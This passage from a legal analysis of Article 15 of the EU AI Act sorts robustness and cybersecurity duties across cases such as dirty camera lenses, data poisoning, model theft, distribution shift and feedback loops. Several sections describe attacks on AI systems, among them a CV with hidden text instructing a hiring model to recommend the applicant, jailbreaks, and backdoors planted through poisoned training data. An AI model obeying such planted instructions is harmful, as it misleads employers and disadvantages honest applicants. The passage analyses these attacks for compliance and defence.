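"Unauthorised" more plausibly describes a person who has no permission for the particular act than one who has no right to use the system. The second reading would cover a hacker who breaks into a server. But the same paragraph lists adversarial examples, which an attacker can often submit in the ordinary way, as an applicant or a passing driver. If the right to submit an input made someone authorised, much of the duty on adversarial examples would disappear.

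AESIA's *Cybersecurity guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, takes the wider view. It says that users, "legitimate or not", may carry out attacks, and gives the example of a legitimate user who extracts earlier users' queries. This view would also cover a jailbreak, in which a user words a request so that a language model ignores its safety rules.

"Third parties" is harder to apply to staff, since a deployer's employee would not normally count as a third party. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, excludes from its definition of "third party" people authorised to process data under an organisation's direct authority. A court could borrow that definition but would not have to. AESIA includes "internal third parties with inadequate functions", which presumably means staff whose jobs do not entitle them to do what they did.

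The words "use, outputs or performance" cover more than wrong answers. Since performance means achieving the intended purpose, someone who floods the tunnel system with data until it stops responding has altered its performance. The words do not clearly cover an attack that only extracts information from the system.

The phrase "exploiting system vulnerabilities" excludes some deliberate interference because it suggests a weakness that a better system would not have. A vandal can smash a tunnel camera, but any camera breaks if someone hits it hard enough, so it would be odd to call this a vulnerability of the AI system. Similarly, an applicant who invents a degree deceives the hiring tool, but could deceive a recruiter in the same way.

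### Sorting the disputed cases

The table applies these conditions to nine cases. The second column gives the most plausible legal answer, which no court has confirmed.

| Case | Place in the AI Act | Machine learning usage | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on a camera lens | 15(4) | Natural robustness | Very little |
| A sticker placed to mislead a camera | 15(5) | Adversarial example | Very little |
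| The same sticker, there by chance | 15(4) | Natural robustness | How rare an event the provider must plan for |
| An applicant rewords a truthful CV to suit the model | Probably 15(4) | Strategic behaviour | Whether this exploits a vulnerability |
| An applicant hides text addressed to the model | 15(5) | Prompt injection, a form of adversarial input | Whether the applicant is "unauthorised" |
| An authorised employee falsifies inputs | Unclear | Usually outside robustness | Whether the employee is a "third party" and the system has a vulnerability |
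| Training labels wrong by mistake | Article 10, and 15(4) for the resulting errors | Label noise | What 15(4) adds to Article 10 |
| Training labels wrong by design | 15(5) | Data poisoning | Who counts as a "third party" |
| Theft of a model that changes no output | Possibly 15(5) | Model theft, usually outside robustness | Whether an attack must alter something |

Machine learning researchers also use "robustness" in different ways. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) defines it as stability in performance, safety and security across contexts and time. By that definition, most of the cases in the table concern robustness, so the term does not help to separate them.

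The dirty lens and the chance sticker both fall under paragraph 4, but they require different work. The tunnel company can foresee dirt, photograph vehicles through dirty lenses and have the system request cleaning when the image gets worse. It is unlikely to think of the sticker or include one in its ordinary tests. But if a test against deliberate attacks reveals the weakness and the company doesn't correct it, the company would find it hard to argue that the system is "as resilient as possible" to the same sticker appearing by chance.

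The CV cases depend on how the hiring tool works. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, simple tools count the keywords a CV shares with the job description, weighting some more heavily than others. Many newer tools turn both texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and measure how similar they are, while some ask a language model for a recommendation. An applicant who replaces "kept the accounts" with the job description's word "bookkeeping" may therefore rank higher, although no fact in the CV has changed.

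Paragraph 4 seems to fit this case better than paragraph 5, although a lawyer could argue for paragraph 5 because the applicant intends to change an output and exploits the tool's reliance on particular words. An employer that invites CVs allows applicants to choose their own words as long as what they write is true. The tool still has a weakness, because it ranks two equally qualified people differently if only one of them guesses the words it favours. That is arguably an inconsistency due to interaction with people, which paragraph 4 mentions. Machine learning researchers use the term strategic classification for problems in which people adapt their data to a model. Such behaviour does not fit well under natural robustness, since the applicant is reacting to the model, or under adversarial robustness, since the higher ranking may be the correct one.

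Hidden text fits paragraph 5 much better. The applicant hides an instruction in their CV, invisible to human readers, that tells the model to recommend them. They have permission to submit a CV but not to give the tool instructions. This works because a language model cannot reliably distinguish the document it is processing from the instructions it should follow, which is a vulnerability of the system. The usual robustness measures still need adapting, since a limit on the size of pixel changes has no equivalent for a hidden paragraph. The provider could instead test the system with any added text that leaves the applicant's qualifications unchanged.

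Suppose a public authority uses AI to decide who receives benefits, and an authorised clerk enters a false income so that a relative qualifies. The model gives the right answer for the data it receives. AESIA's reading of "third parties" would cover a colleague who was not authorised to edit the file, but entering incomes is this clerk's job. Paragraph 4 also fits badly, because a deliberate lie is not an error in the ordinary sense. Article 15 may therefore not apply at all. Article 26 makes deployers responsible for the relevance of the input data they control, and requiring a second signature might prevent the fraud more effectively than any change to the model. Article 15 could apply if the software let every clerk alter old records without leaving a log, because the provider would then have left a vulnerability that the clerk could exploit. Whether it applies may depend more on the access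 rights that the provider built into the product than on the clerk's intent.

Intent affects which article applies to wrong training labels. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* links inaccurate labels and erroneous data to Article 10, which governs training data, and deliberate data poisoning to Article 15(5). AESIA also leaves unintentional changes in the training data to a separate guide. Article 15(4) can still apply to errors the finished system makes because of mistaken labels.

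The damage from wrong labels depends on which images have them. Suppose 200 of the X-ray company's 10,000 training images (2%) are mislabeled. If tired radiologists made these mistakes at random, about five would fall among the 250 images from one clinic, and the model could probably still learn to read that clinic's images. If an attacker placed all 200 there, 80% of the clinic's labels would be wrong, and the model might learn to call its sick patients healthy, even though the overall share of wrong labels would still be 2%. A faulty program for importing labels could do the same damage by accident, so the company should check the labels clinic by clinic whichever article applies.

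A paid labeller who guesses to finish sooner is a harder case. The guesses are deliberate, but the labeller does not intend to change the model's behaviour, so under the intent test these labels would count as mistakes, not poisoning.

Model theft raises the opposite difficulty, because the thief acts on purpose but may change nothing. The opening sentence of paragraph 5 covers only attempts to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, and a copied model keeps working as before. The paragraph's later reference to "confidentiality attacks" is a better basis for including theft, and AESIA lists both model theft and extraction, in which an attacker builds a similar model from the system's answers. However, the recitals on high-risk systems do not mention model theft, whereas Recital 115 names it as a danger for general-purpose models.

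The Act's purpose suggests a middle position. It protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so a competitor's theft of a trade secret is not its main concern. But a stolen model can endanger patients if it reveals their records or lets an attacker prepare altered images in private. AESIA mentions the second danger, explaining that extraction can help an attacker move from one kind of attack to another. A provider therefore has good reason to protect the model under paragraph 5, at least where theft would make such attacks easier.

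### Poisoning, confidentiality attacks and model flaws

Testing a model only against adversarial examples leaves most of paragraph 5 uncovered. Data poisoning, for example, can plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a certain trigger. Without the trigger the model can perform normally, so high accuracy on ordinary test images does not rule out a backdoor.

Definitions of model poisoning differ. The article ties it to "pre-trained components used in training", such as a model the provider downloads and adapts. AESIA describes it as direct manipulation of the model, usually during an update or in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. A hospital that sent corrupted updates to such a project would be poisoning the model under AESIA's definition, but whether an update counts as a pre-trained component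 is debatable. The general duty in the first sentence of paragraph 5 would probably cover the attack anyway.

Some defences against poisoning can make a model less robust to ordinary variation. AESIA recommends that providers keep data sources under version control, check whether the distribution of the training data stays stable, and look for outliers. It also warns them to examine an outlier before deleting it, because valid data can lie at the extremes. For example, an automatic filter might flag images of a rare disease. If the X-ray company removed them as possible poison, the model would perform worse for patients with that disease.

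Confidentiality attacks need different defences. In one of AESIA's examples, a provider trains a benefits system on ten years of anonymised decisions. It still considers membership inference, which reveals whether a person's record was in the training data, a relevant risk and uses differential privacy against it. This technique adds random noise so that the result depends very little on any one record. In its standard form, it guarantees that

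> P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here M is the training procedure, D and D′ are any two training sets that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible trained models. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, for example from 20% to 22.1%. An attacker who sees the trained model therefore learns little about whether that person was in the data. The guarantee does not cover whether the model is right about the person, and the noise can reduce accuracy, often most for groups with few records. A provider that adds noise to protect confidentiality therefore has to measure accuracy again.

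"Model flaws" is the vaguest item in paragraph 5. AESIA divides these flaws into defects in the model itself, such as those caused by biased training data or design errors, and defects in how the provider connects the model to other software, such as wrong settings or insecure libraries. AESIA covers both kinds under the heading of attacks, and *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* lists the "exploitation" of model flaws. Both sources add an attacker, which the item itself does not mention.

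If the duty on model flaws applied even without an attacker, it would be very wide. Almost any systematic error is a flaw in the model, including the triage model's difficulty with a new scanner, so paragraph 5 would cover much of what paragraph 4 already covers. But the first sentence of paragraph 5 concerns attempts by third parties, which suggests a narrower duty. The more convincing reading is that paragraph 5 applies to a flaw if someone could exploit it, and the flaw's ordinary effects fall under paragraph 4.

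AESIA's cybersecurity guide partly departs from this division. It calls feedback loops a fundamental concept of AI cybersecurity, although Article 15 covers them in paragraph 4 and they can arise without an attacker. Its list of vulnerabilities also includes differences between the environments where a provider trains a system and those where customers use it, which machine learning researchers would treat as a cause of distribution shift. Following the guide will help a provider with both paragraphs 4 and 5, but the provider cannot assume that everything in it falls under the legal cybersecurity requirement.

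### Which vulnerabilities are specific to AI

Article 15(5) lists measures to address "AI specific vulnerabilities" but does not define the term. Nolte and colleagues propose imagining the same system with a rule-based component in place of the model. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI; otherwise, it is an ordinary vulnerability.

Data poisoning passes the test because a component that follows rules written by people has no training data to poison. A stolen administrator password fails it because the thief could change the settings of either version. The test also fits the structure of the Act, since Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute human-defined rules from the definition of AI. The imagined replacement would therefore usually take the product outside the Act.

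The test can give different results for tricks that look alike. An applicant might hide keywords in a CV, which would work on a simple keyword counter as well as on a language model, so this vulnerability is not specific to AI. If the hidden text instead instructs the model to recommend the applicant, the vulnerability is specific to AI, because the instruction would not work on a keyword counter.

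The result also depends on which replacement one imagines. An attacker could fool a rule that flags every X-ray with a spot brighter than a fixed threshold by making the spot slightly darker, though the change that misleads the model might not fool the rule. To match Article 15(5), which counts adversarial examples as specific to AI, the test must be whether the particular weakness would vanish, not whether every similar weakness would. For some tasks, such as reading a free-form CV, no rule-based program performs well enough to be a realistic comparison.

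A vulnerability that fails the test still falls under the general duty in paragraph 5. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the Commission's original proposal by its Joint Research Centre, applies the cybersecurity requirement to the AI system as a whole. The X-ray company must therefore protect its passwords, servers and network connections too. AESIA's guide does not cover general IT security but points providers to existing standards for it, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security.

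Many attacks combine both kinds of vulnerability. Someone might use a stolen password to reach the training images and then change their labels. Only the second step, a form of data poisoning, is specific to AI, but better password controls might have prevented it. A company would be making a mistake if it gave the two problems to separate teams and had nobody examine how an attacker could get from one to the other.

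### Whether paragraph 5 requires organisational measures

Nolte and colleagues point out that paragraph 5 mentions only "technical solutions". Lawmakers may have left out organisational measures deliberately, because they included them in paragraph 4 and could easily have repeated the phrase. If so, an authority could not find a breach of paragraph 5 merely because a provider had failed to train its staff.

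The same paragraph also supports the opposite reading. Its first sentence requires resilience against attacks but does not limit how the provider achieves it. The measures for AI-specific vulnerabilities must also "respond to" and "resolve" attacks, which software can rarely do alone. For example, if the X-ray company's monitor detects poisoned labels, a person has to decide whether to withdraw the model.

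AESIA expects providers to name the people responsible for monitoring security, set a minimum frequency for audits, keep an inventory of everyone who works on the system, and involve the data protection officer from the design stage. AESIA's guide does not explain how these organisational duties follow from a paragraph that mentions only technical solutions, and it states that it does not replace or develop the law. It is good evidence of what a Spanish regulator may look for but weak evidence of what the article means.

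The gap may have a limited effect in practice. Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system with written procedures, including for testing and data management. Many measures are also both technical and organisational, such as an access policy enforced by software. The dispute matters most for purely organisational measures, such as training staff to recognise fraud or having two people approve a change to the training data. The European standard on AI cybersecurity, still in draft, could make some of these part of the usual way to comply.

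### Why the Cybersecurity Act's definition does not fit

The intent test conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, whose concept of a cyber threat includes accidents and could cover even dirt on the tunnel camera's lens. Article 2(1) defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect systems and people from such threats. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 51 is equally broad on certification, requiring schemes to protect data against "accidental or unauthorised" loss and alteration, among other things.

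This breadth matters because, under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, such certificates can create a presumption of conformity only with the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements they cover.

Suppose a company obtains a certificate for its hiring tool. The assessors have confirmed that the tool blocks unauthorised logins and recovers applicants' data after a disk failure, but they have not tested it with hidden text. The certificate supports a presumption of compliance for the logins but not for the hidden text. Whether the presumption also covers recovery from the disk failure depends on what "cybersecurity" means in Article 15(1). If the word has the wide meaning of the Cybersecurity Act, recovery is covered. If it refers only to protection against attacks, recovery belongs to robustness, for which Article 42(2) gives no presumption. The company could still use the assessors' findings as evidence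 under Article 15(4), but it would have to make the argument itself.

The AI Act contains no cross-reference that settles the meaning of "cybersecurity". The Cyber Resilience Act adopts the definition in Article 2(1) of the Cybersecurity Act, as the cross-references in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* show. One can infer either that lawmakers chose not to adopt that definition in the AI Act, or that a word used in three connected EU laws should have the same meaning in each. The list of attacks in Article 15(5) favours the narrower meaning for that paragraph, but it does not settle the meaning in Article 15(1).

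Certificates may soon have greater legal effect. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would replace the 2019 law (Pingen, *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). According to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026), certification under the proposal would create a presumption of conformity with requirements in other relevant legislation. If lawmakers adopt this without aligning the definitions, more providers will hold certificates that cover accidents as well as attacks, and authorities will have to work out which parts count towards Article 15.

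### Compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act offers a second way to show legal cybersecurity. It sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware, software and the remote data processing that belongs to them. Its Article 12(1), reproduced in Prighter's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, treats a high-risk AI system as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 on three conditions:

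- the product meets the essential cybersecurity requirements in Part I of Annex I, which include protection against unauthorised access;
- the manufacturer's processes meet the requirements in Part II, which deal with finding and fixing vulnerabilities;
- the EU declaration of conformity, the document in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

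The last condition prevents manufacturers from using the route to get around Article 15. Taylor Wessing (2025) says the Cyber Resilience Act gives technical content to the open term "cybersecurity" in the AI Act, and the only condition it mentions for compliance is meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. But those requirements apply to all kinds of digital products and do not mention adversarial examples. A manufacturer that met them but ignored hidden text in CVs would struggle to demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires. Under Recital 77, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning.

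The condition on processes also affects the dispute over organisational measures. Part II requires a manufacturer to test its product regularly, deal with vulnerabilities without delay and have a policy for people who report them. A provider that uses the Cyber Resilience Act must therefore show how it handles vulnerabilities, so it cannot argue that it needs only technical solutions, as a provider relying directly on Article 15(5) can.

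Some providers cannot use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to products under the Medical Devices Regulation, so the X-ray company has to show by other means that its triage software is secure. The Act does cover a hiring tool that employers install on their own computers. If employers use the tool only through a website, the provider would first have to establish that the Act applies, because it covers remote processing only as part of a product.

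Providers who can use the route usually avoid a double assessment. Taylor Wessing explains that, under Article 12(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act's procedure applies to products that fall under both laws. The maker of a hiring tool would normally assess compliance with both sets of requirements internally. Exceptions apply to products that the Cyber Resilience Act lists as important or critical, some of which need a stricter security assessment than the AI Act alone would require.

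The law firm Hannes Snellman gives 11 December 2027 as the date from which Article 12 applies, nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to hiring tools and other Annex III systems. The matching provision in the AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

If the hiring tool's declaration covers hidden instructions, the company can rely on it for that attack. This route does not cover robustness, so the company must still show under paragraph 4 how the tool treats two truthful versions of the same CV.

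## Which changes in the data a provider must plan for

Under Article 15(4), the maker of a hiring tool must consider the different ways truthful applicants write, just as the X-ray company must consider the scanners hospitals own. Neither company can test every input that might arrive. The machine learning definition of natural robustness does not determine which distribution shifts a provider should plan for. The AI Act limits the duty through the system's intended purpose and the conditions a provider can reasonably foresee.

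The gap in risk between a training distribution P and a deployment distribution Q exists for any Q. The X-ray company could measure it for a scanner in the next town or for X-rays of dogs, and both figures would be true of the model. A legal duty needs a limited set of distributions, here called 𝒬:

> Risk(f, Q) − Risk(f, P) ≤ τ, for every Q in 𝒬

Here τ is the largest acceptable rise in the error rate. Machine learning provides ways to measure the left side, while the system's intended purpose largely determines what belongs in 𝒬. For example, if software is intended for human patients, its provider does not have to make it work on X-rays of dogs.

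### How the intended purpose limits the duty

The European Union's definition of intended purpose, in Article 3(12), includes the specific context and conditions of use. It covers what the provider states in the instructions for use and the technical documentation, and also in promotional and sales materials. If the X-ray company promises in its brochure that the software works with any scanner, a line in the manual limiting it to two models will probably not protect the company.

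Article 9 extends the provider's analysis to "reasonably foreseeable misuse" (European Commission, *Article 9*). According to Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, this means use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a hospital might use triage software designed for adults on children's X-rays when no specialist is on duty.

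The company must evaluate that risk, but the Act is less clear about what it must then do. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks of intended use and does not mention misuse. Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce the risks evaluated under all of paragraph 2, as far as technically feasible through design. If the duty to reduce risks covers only intended use, the company could assess the risk to children and warn hospitals about it. If the duty also covers misuse, the company should also have the software read the patient's age from the image file and leave children's scans unsorted. Article 9(3) excludes risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce through design or information, but an age check is easy enough to add that the company could hardly rely on this exclusion.

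The Act comes closest to naming distribution shift in Article 10, on data. Under paragraph 4, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data sets must take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, to the extent that the intended purpose requires. Meeting this duty reduces the difference between P and Q, for example when a provider collects images from hospitals like those of its customers, whereas a robust model works despite the difference. Providers will usually need both suitable data and a robust model, since customers change their equipment after the sale.

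Recital 75 (reproduced on euaiact.com) seems to go further than the intended purpose, because it mentions "unexpected situations", which a provider cannot list in advance. However, it also suggests fail-safe plans. For inputs outside 𝒬, a provider can therefore aim for a product that detects the problem and stops, which is more realistic than a correct answer to every input.

### In-domain and out-of-distribution robustness

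ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests, also starts from the use the designers intended. It defines a system's domain as the range of inputs the system should process. In-domain robustness concerns special conditions within that range, including rare ones. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside the range, and familiar kinds of data in unfamiliar proportions.

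The draft illustrates the distinction with a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices, a poor microphone and technical terms borrowed from English fall under in-domain robustness. Austrian German is out of distribution because its vocabulary and pronunciation differ. A developer may still test the recogniser on it to show users what would happen if they used it that way, but the draft explains that such a test does not mean the system is designed for Austrian German.

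In another of the draft's examples, the intended speakers are half men and half women, but in use 80% are men. The draft classes this change as out of distribution, although every speaker is of a kind that the developer planned for. Such a change can alter the average error rate even if the model performs as before for each group. Suppose the recogniser gets 6% of men's words wrong and 10% of women's. Its average error rate is 8% with equal numbers, 6.8% with 80% men and 9.2% with 80% women.

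The boundary between in-domain and out-of-distribution data therefore differs from the legal boundary. The table applies both schemes to hypothetical software that uses the recogniser to rank emergency calls by urgency, a use that Annex III lists.

| Change | Class in draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Most plausible position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the telephone line | In-domain | The provider must plan for it under Article 15(4) |
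| 80% of callers are women, up from 50% | Out-of-distribution | The same, because the product is for all callers |
| Austrian visitors call a control centre in Munich | Out-of-distribution | The same, because such calls are foreseeable in normal use |
| A centre in Salzburg uses the product, although the instructions limit it to Germany | Out-of-distribution | Foreseeable misuse, which the provider must evaluate under Article 9 |
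| A company uses it to transcribe Swiss business meetings | Out-of-distribution | Probably no duty, because this is a different purpose |
| A caller plays a sound designed to mislead the recogniser | In-domain | Article 15(5) |

The last row follows from the draft, which places adversarial robustness within the domain. This makes technical sense, since a slightly altered recording is still a recording of German speech. But it means a provider who reported only "in-domain robustness" could be combining evidence for paragraphs 4 and 5 in one figure.

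The visitors in Munich matter most for a provider. The provider chooses the intended purpose, but it cannot sell a product for a place and then exclude people who predictably live in or visit that place. An authority would look at who calls an emergency number in a city near the Austrian border, even if an engineer had defined the domain as German as spoken in Germany and the system had passed every in-domain test.

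This does not require the company to make the recogniser work well on Austrian German. The draft allows a system to achieve robustness through organisational measures, such as handing control to an operator, in which case testers should examine how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the Munich centre receives 1,000 calls a day, 20 of them in Austrian German, and a detector flags 95% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the others. Operators would receive 19 of the 20 Austrian German calls and about 29 others. The company would have to show that operators can handle these 48 extra calls a day and that one missed call a day is acceptable.

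### Robustness of what, and robustness to what

Even within the system's intended purpose, a provider has to choose among many possible tests. *Lost in Vagueness* distinguishes what must stay stable ("robustness of what") from what the system must withstand ("robustness to what"), and the provider can use this distinction to narrow the choice.

Which aspect of a system's performance must be robust depends on which errors do the most harm. A shop might tolerate false alerts from software that detects shoplifters if it catches most thieves, so the software's provider would check whether the detection rate stays high when the data changes.

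The paper identifies three influences on what a system should be robust to: the use case, the data and the model. Resistance to attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may matter little to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Noise, blur or bad weather can degrade images, while text can vary in its characters, words or whole sentences. Different model designs are also sensitive to different changes.

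The paper then compares two studies that used convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model, to detect disease in medical images. Both measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUROC is 0.5 for a model that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect model.

In the kidney cancer study, researchers trained a model on tissue slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and tested it on slides from Aachen in Germany. They ran six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. They also tried adversarial training and a variant of the network with separate normalisation steps, and used 450 image tiles to examine how badly the attacks misled the model. They reported the attack success rate and AUROC.

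In the chest X-ray study, researchers used images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, to train a model to detect signs of tuberculosis. They tested it on other images from that hospital and on a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. They ran no attacks. For them, robustness meant that the AUROC stayed similar between Chinese and American patients.

*Lost in Vagueness* uses the comparison to show that small differences in context can lead to very different tests. It considers deliberate manipulation a plausible risk in digital pathology, whereas it expects the X-ray model to be used on patients from a different population. This explains well why the two research teams chose different tests, but a provider under the AI Act has less freedom. Paragraphs 4 and 5 apply to both products, so the maker of the kidney software must also consider new laboratories and the maker of the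 tuberculosis software must also consider attacks, although context can justify less effort on one of the two risks.

The kidney study also contained a natural shift, from the American collection to the Aachen slides, that could have served as a second test. In the chest X-ray study, the meaning of the labels changed along with the population. The Shenzhen images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the American labels recorded features associated with tuberculosis, in a collection that also included other lung abnormalities. Some of any fall in AUROC could therefore come from the change in labels. A provider that attributed the whole fall to the different patients might collect more American images and still not solve the problem.

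AUROC has another weakness as the answer to "robustness of what". It depends only on how the model ranks patients, but triage software also needs a cut-off score. If a new scanner lowered every patient's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but patients who had been just above the cut-off would fall below it and the software would label them "healthy".

### What happened at new hospitals

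A model's accuracy can fall sharply at a new site. In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, a benchmark for distribution shift built from ten datasets. For one of them, they trained models to recognise tumours in images of lymph node tissue from three hospitals. With standard training, accuracy was about 93% on new images from those hospitals and about 70% on images from another hospital. Laboratories routinely differ in how they stain and scan tissue, so a provider could not call this shift unforeseeable.

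The other result concerns a widely used model sold by Epic, an American maker of hospital record software. The model warned staff when a patient might develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

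The sepsis study measured performance at one site and was not designed to isolate distribution shift. The developer and the researchers may have defined "sepsis" differently, and a model can look better if it gets credit for warnings that arrive after doctors have begun treatment. But the cause of a performance gap matters less for Article 15 than for research. If the University of Michigan had been an EU hospital within the product's intended purpose, the provider would have had to explain why the accuracy the hospital observed was so far from the level expected in the product's instructions.

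Both results are old, and newer models trained on more varied data may lose less performance. They still support testing a medical product at several sites that supplied no training data before claiming that it works at sites of that kind.

### What "consistently throughout their lifecycle" means

A test before sale covers only the conditions at that time. But Article 15(1), as worded on the European Commission's website, also requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle".

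Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act does not define "lifecycle" and uses "lifetime" in Article 12. The words could be synonyms, or "lifetime" could mean the years in operation and "lifecycle" the whole period from design to withdrawal. Article 2(8) exempts systems from the requirements during development, except when they are tested in real-world conditions. The wider meaning would therefore mainly encourage providers to plan for consistency during design.

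The Act does not define "consistently" either. Nolte and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often measure how much a metric varies over time, and suggest that low variance could count as consistent performance. If a₁ to a_T are the results in T periods and ā is their average, the variance is:

> Variance = [ (a₁ − ā)² + … + (a_T − ā)² ] / T

Variance is easy to calculate but leaves out information, as the example of three hypothetical triage systems illustrates. The table gives the percentage of sick patients that each system detects each month.

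| System | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily poor | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Improving | 90 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 5 |
| Declining | 96 | 94 | 92 | 90 | 93 | 5 |

The system that misses 40 of every 100 sick patients gets a perfect score for consistency. The other two get the same score because variance ignores the order of the results, although only the declining one should worry the hospital. A single average can also hide opposite trends. If detection rose by six points among men and fell by six among an equal number of women, the overall figure would not change.

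Chance also affects the measured detection rate. If a system truly detects 90% of sick patients and the hospital sees 100 of them each month, the measured monthly rate will typically differ from 90% by about three points. That is more than the typical deviation of 2.2 points in the improving and declining systems. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that some variation is unavoidable and that how much is acceptable depends on the context.

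Their suggestion does not make the steadily poor system lawful, because Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of performance as well as consistency. The wording on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page also includes both. Article 9 requires testing to ensure consistent performance for the intended purpose. If the company had set a threshold of 85% for the triage software, the steadily poor system would fail every month.

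One could also read "consistently" as referring to the appropriate level. A system would then perform consistently if it stayed above that level, and a provider would report its worst month and the direction of change instead of the variance. This reading does not penalise improvement or give a provider a reason to make the good months worse. Roth and colleagues warn about that kind of incentive when they describe metrics as imperfect proxies for requirements. They argue that the Act implicitly assumes every requirement has a metric that accurately measures whether a system fulfils it. Variance is not such a metric for consistency unless the provider combines it with a minimum level.

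### Feedback loops

So far, the changes in the data have come from outside the system. In a feedback loop, the system causes them itself. Researchers write the data distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, to show that the data depend on which model is in use. The risk then becomes:

> Risk(θ) = E[ ℓ(θ, z) ], where z comes from D(θ)

Here z is one case, including its label. If a developer replaces θ with a model that does better on the existing data, the data change in response, and the new model may not do better on the changed data.

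Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, each with 100 offences a month. The police have 100 patrols, and each patrol discovers and records one offence a month in the district where it works. For historical reasons, 60 patrols work in A and 40 in B. A company trained a model once and then froze it. Each month the model reads the latest crime records and recommends moving ten patrols to the district with more recorded crime.

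| Month | Patrols in A and B | Recorded offences in A and B | Actual offences in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 100 and 100 |
| 2 | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 | 100 and 100 |
| 3 | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 | 100 and 100 |
| 4 | 90 and 10 | 90 and 10 | 100 and 100 |

The model forecasts more recorded crime in district A, and each month's records match the forecast. The model would get a perfect score on an accuracy test against those records, even though crime in the two districts is equal.

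A more moderate rule would not solve the problem. Suppose a model learns from the records what share of crime occurs in A and sends that share of the patrols there. Here θ is A's share of the patrols, and a share θ of the records drawn from D(θ) come from A. If θ starts at 60%, the model learns 60% again each time it is retrained every month, and its performance is perfectly consistent.

Data that do not depend on the patrols can weaken the feedback loop. Suppose residents report 50 offences in each district, and each patrol discovers half an offence on average. With 60 patrols in A and 40 in B, the records show 80 offences in A and 70 in B, so the model sends 53.3% of the patrols to A. The next month it sends 51.1%, and the shares approach equality. But if residents of B trust the police less and report only 30 offences, A's share settles at 62.5%, even if the patrols start equally divided.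 The provider would have to find out how willing people in each district are to report crime before relying on their reports to correct the loop.

The duty on feedback loops in Article 15(4) applies only to systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. It covers a model that updates itself from new records every month but not the frozen model, even though the frozen model's inputs include records influenced by its own recommendations and its errors grow faster. It is unclear whether a system counts as continuing to learn if the provider retrains it once a year and releases the result as a new version.

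Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers of offline models, which stop learning after training on a fixed dataset, may still have to address feedback loops under Article 15(1), because the loops can reduce accuracy. Article 10(2)(f) is another basis for addressing them, since it requires providers to examine their data for biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and is not limited to systems that keep learning. A provider that retrains its model once a year would therefore have to check whether the model's past recommendations had distorted the new training data.

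Both arguments apply only if the policing tool is high-risk, which is not certain for a tool that ranks places and does not assess individual people. Credit scoring is a clearer case. A bank finds out whether the applicants it accepts repay their loans, but not whether those it rejects would have. If a model wrongly rejects most self-employed applicants, the bank collects hardly any data that could correct the error. This is selection bias, which Nolte and colleagues name as a problem when models learn from newly collected data. The bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject, but it would have to accept some losses.

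### Who must act on drift after the sale

A provider needs information from its customers to notice that the data have changed. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, it must run a monitoring system that actively collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, and must use those data to evaluate whether the AI system still complies. Monitoring should let providers take corrective action in time, according to the Commission's *Recital 155* page. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

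Deployers also have duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. As far as they control the input data, they must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. They must monitor the system according to the instructions and inform the provider where relevant. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must also tell the authority and stop using it.

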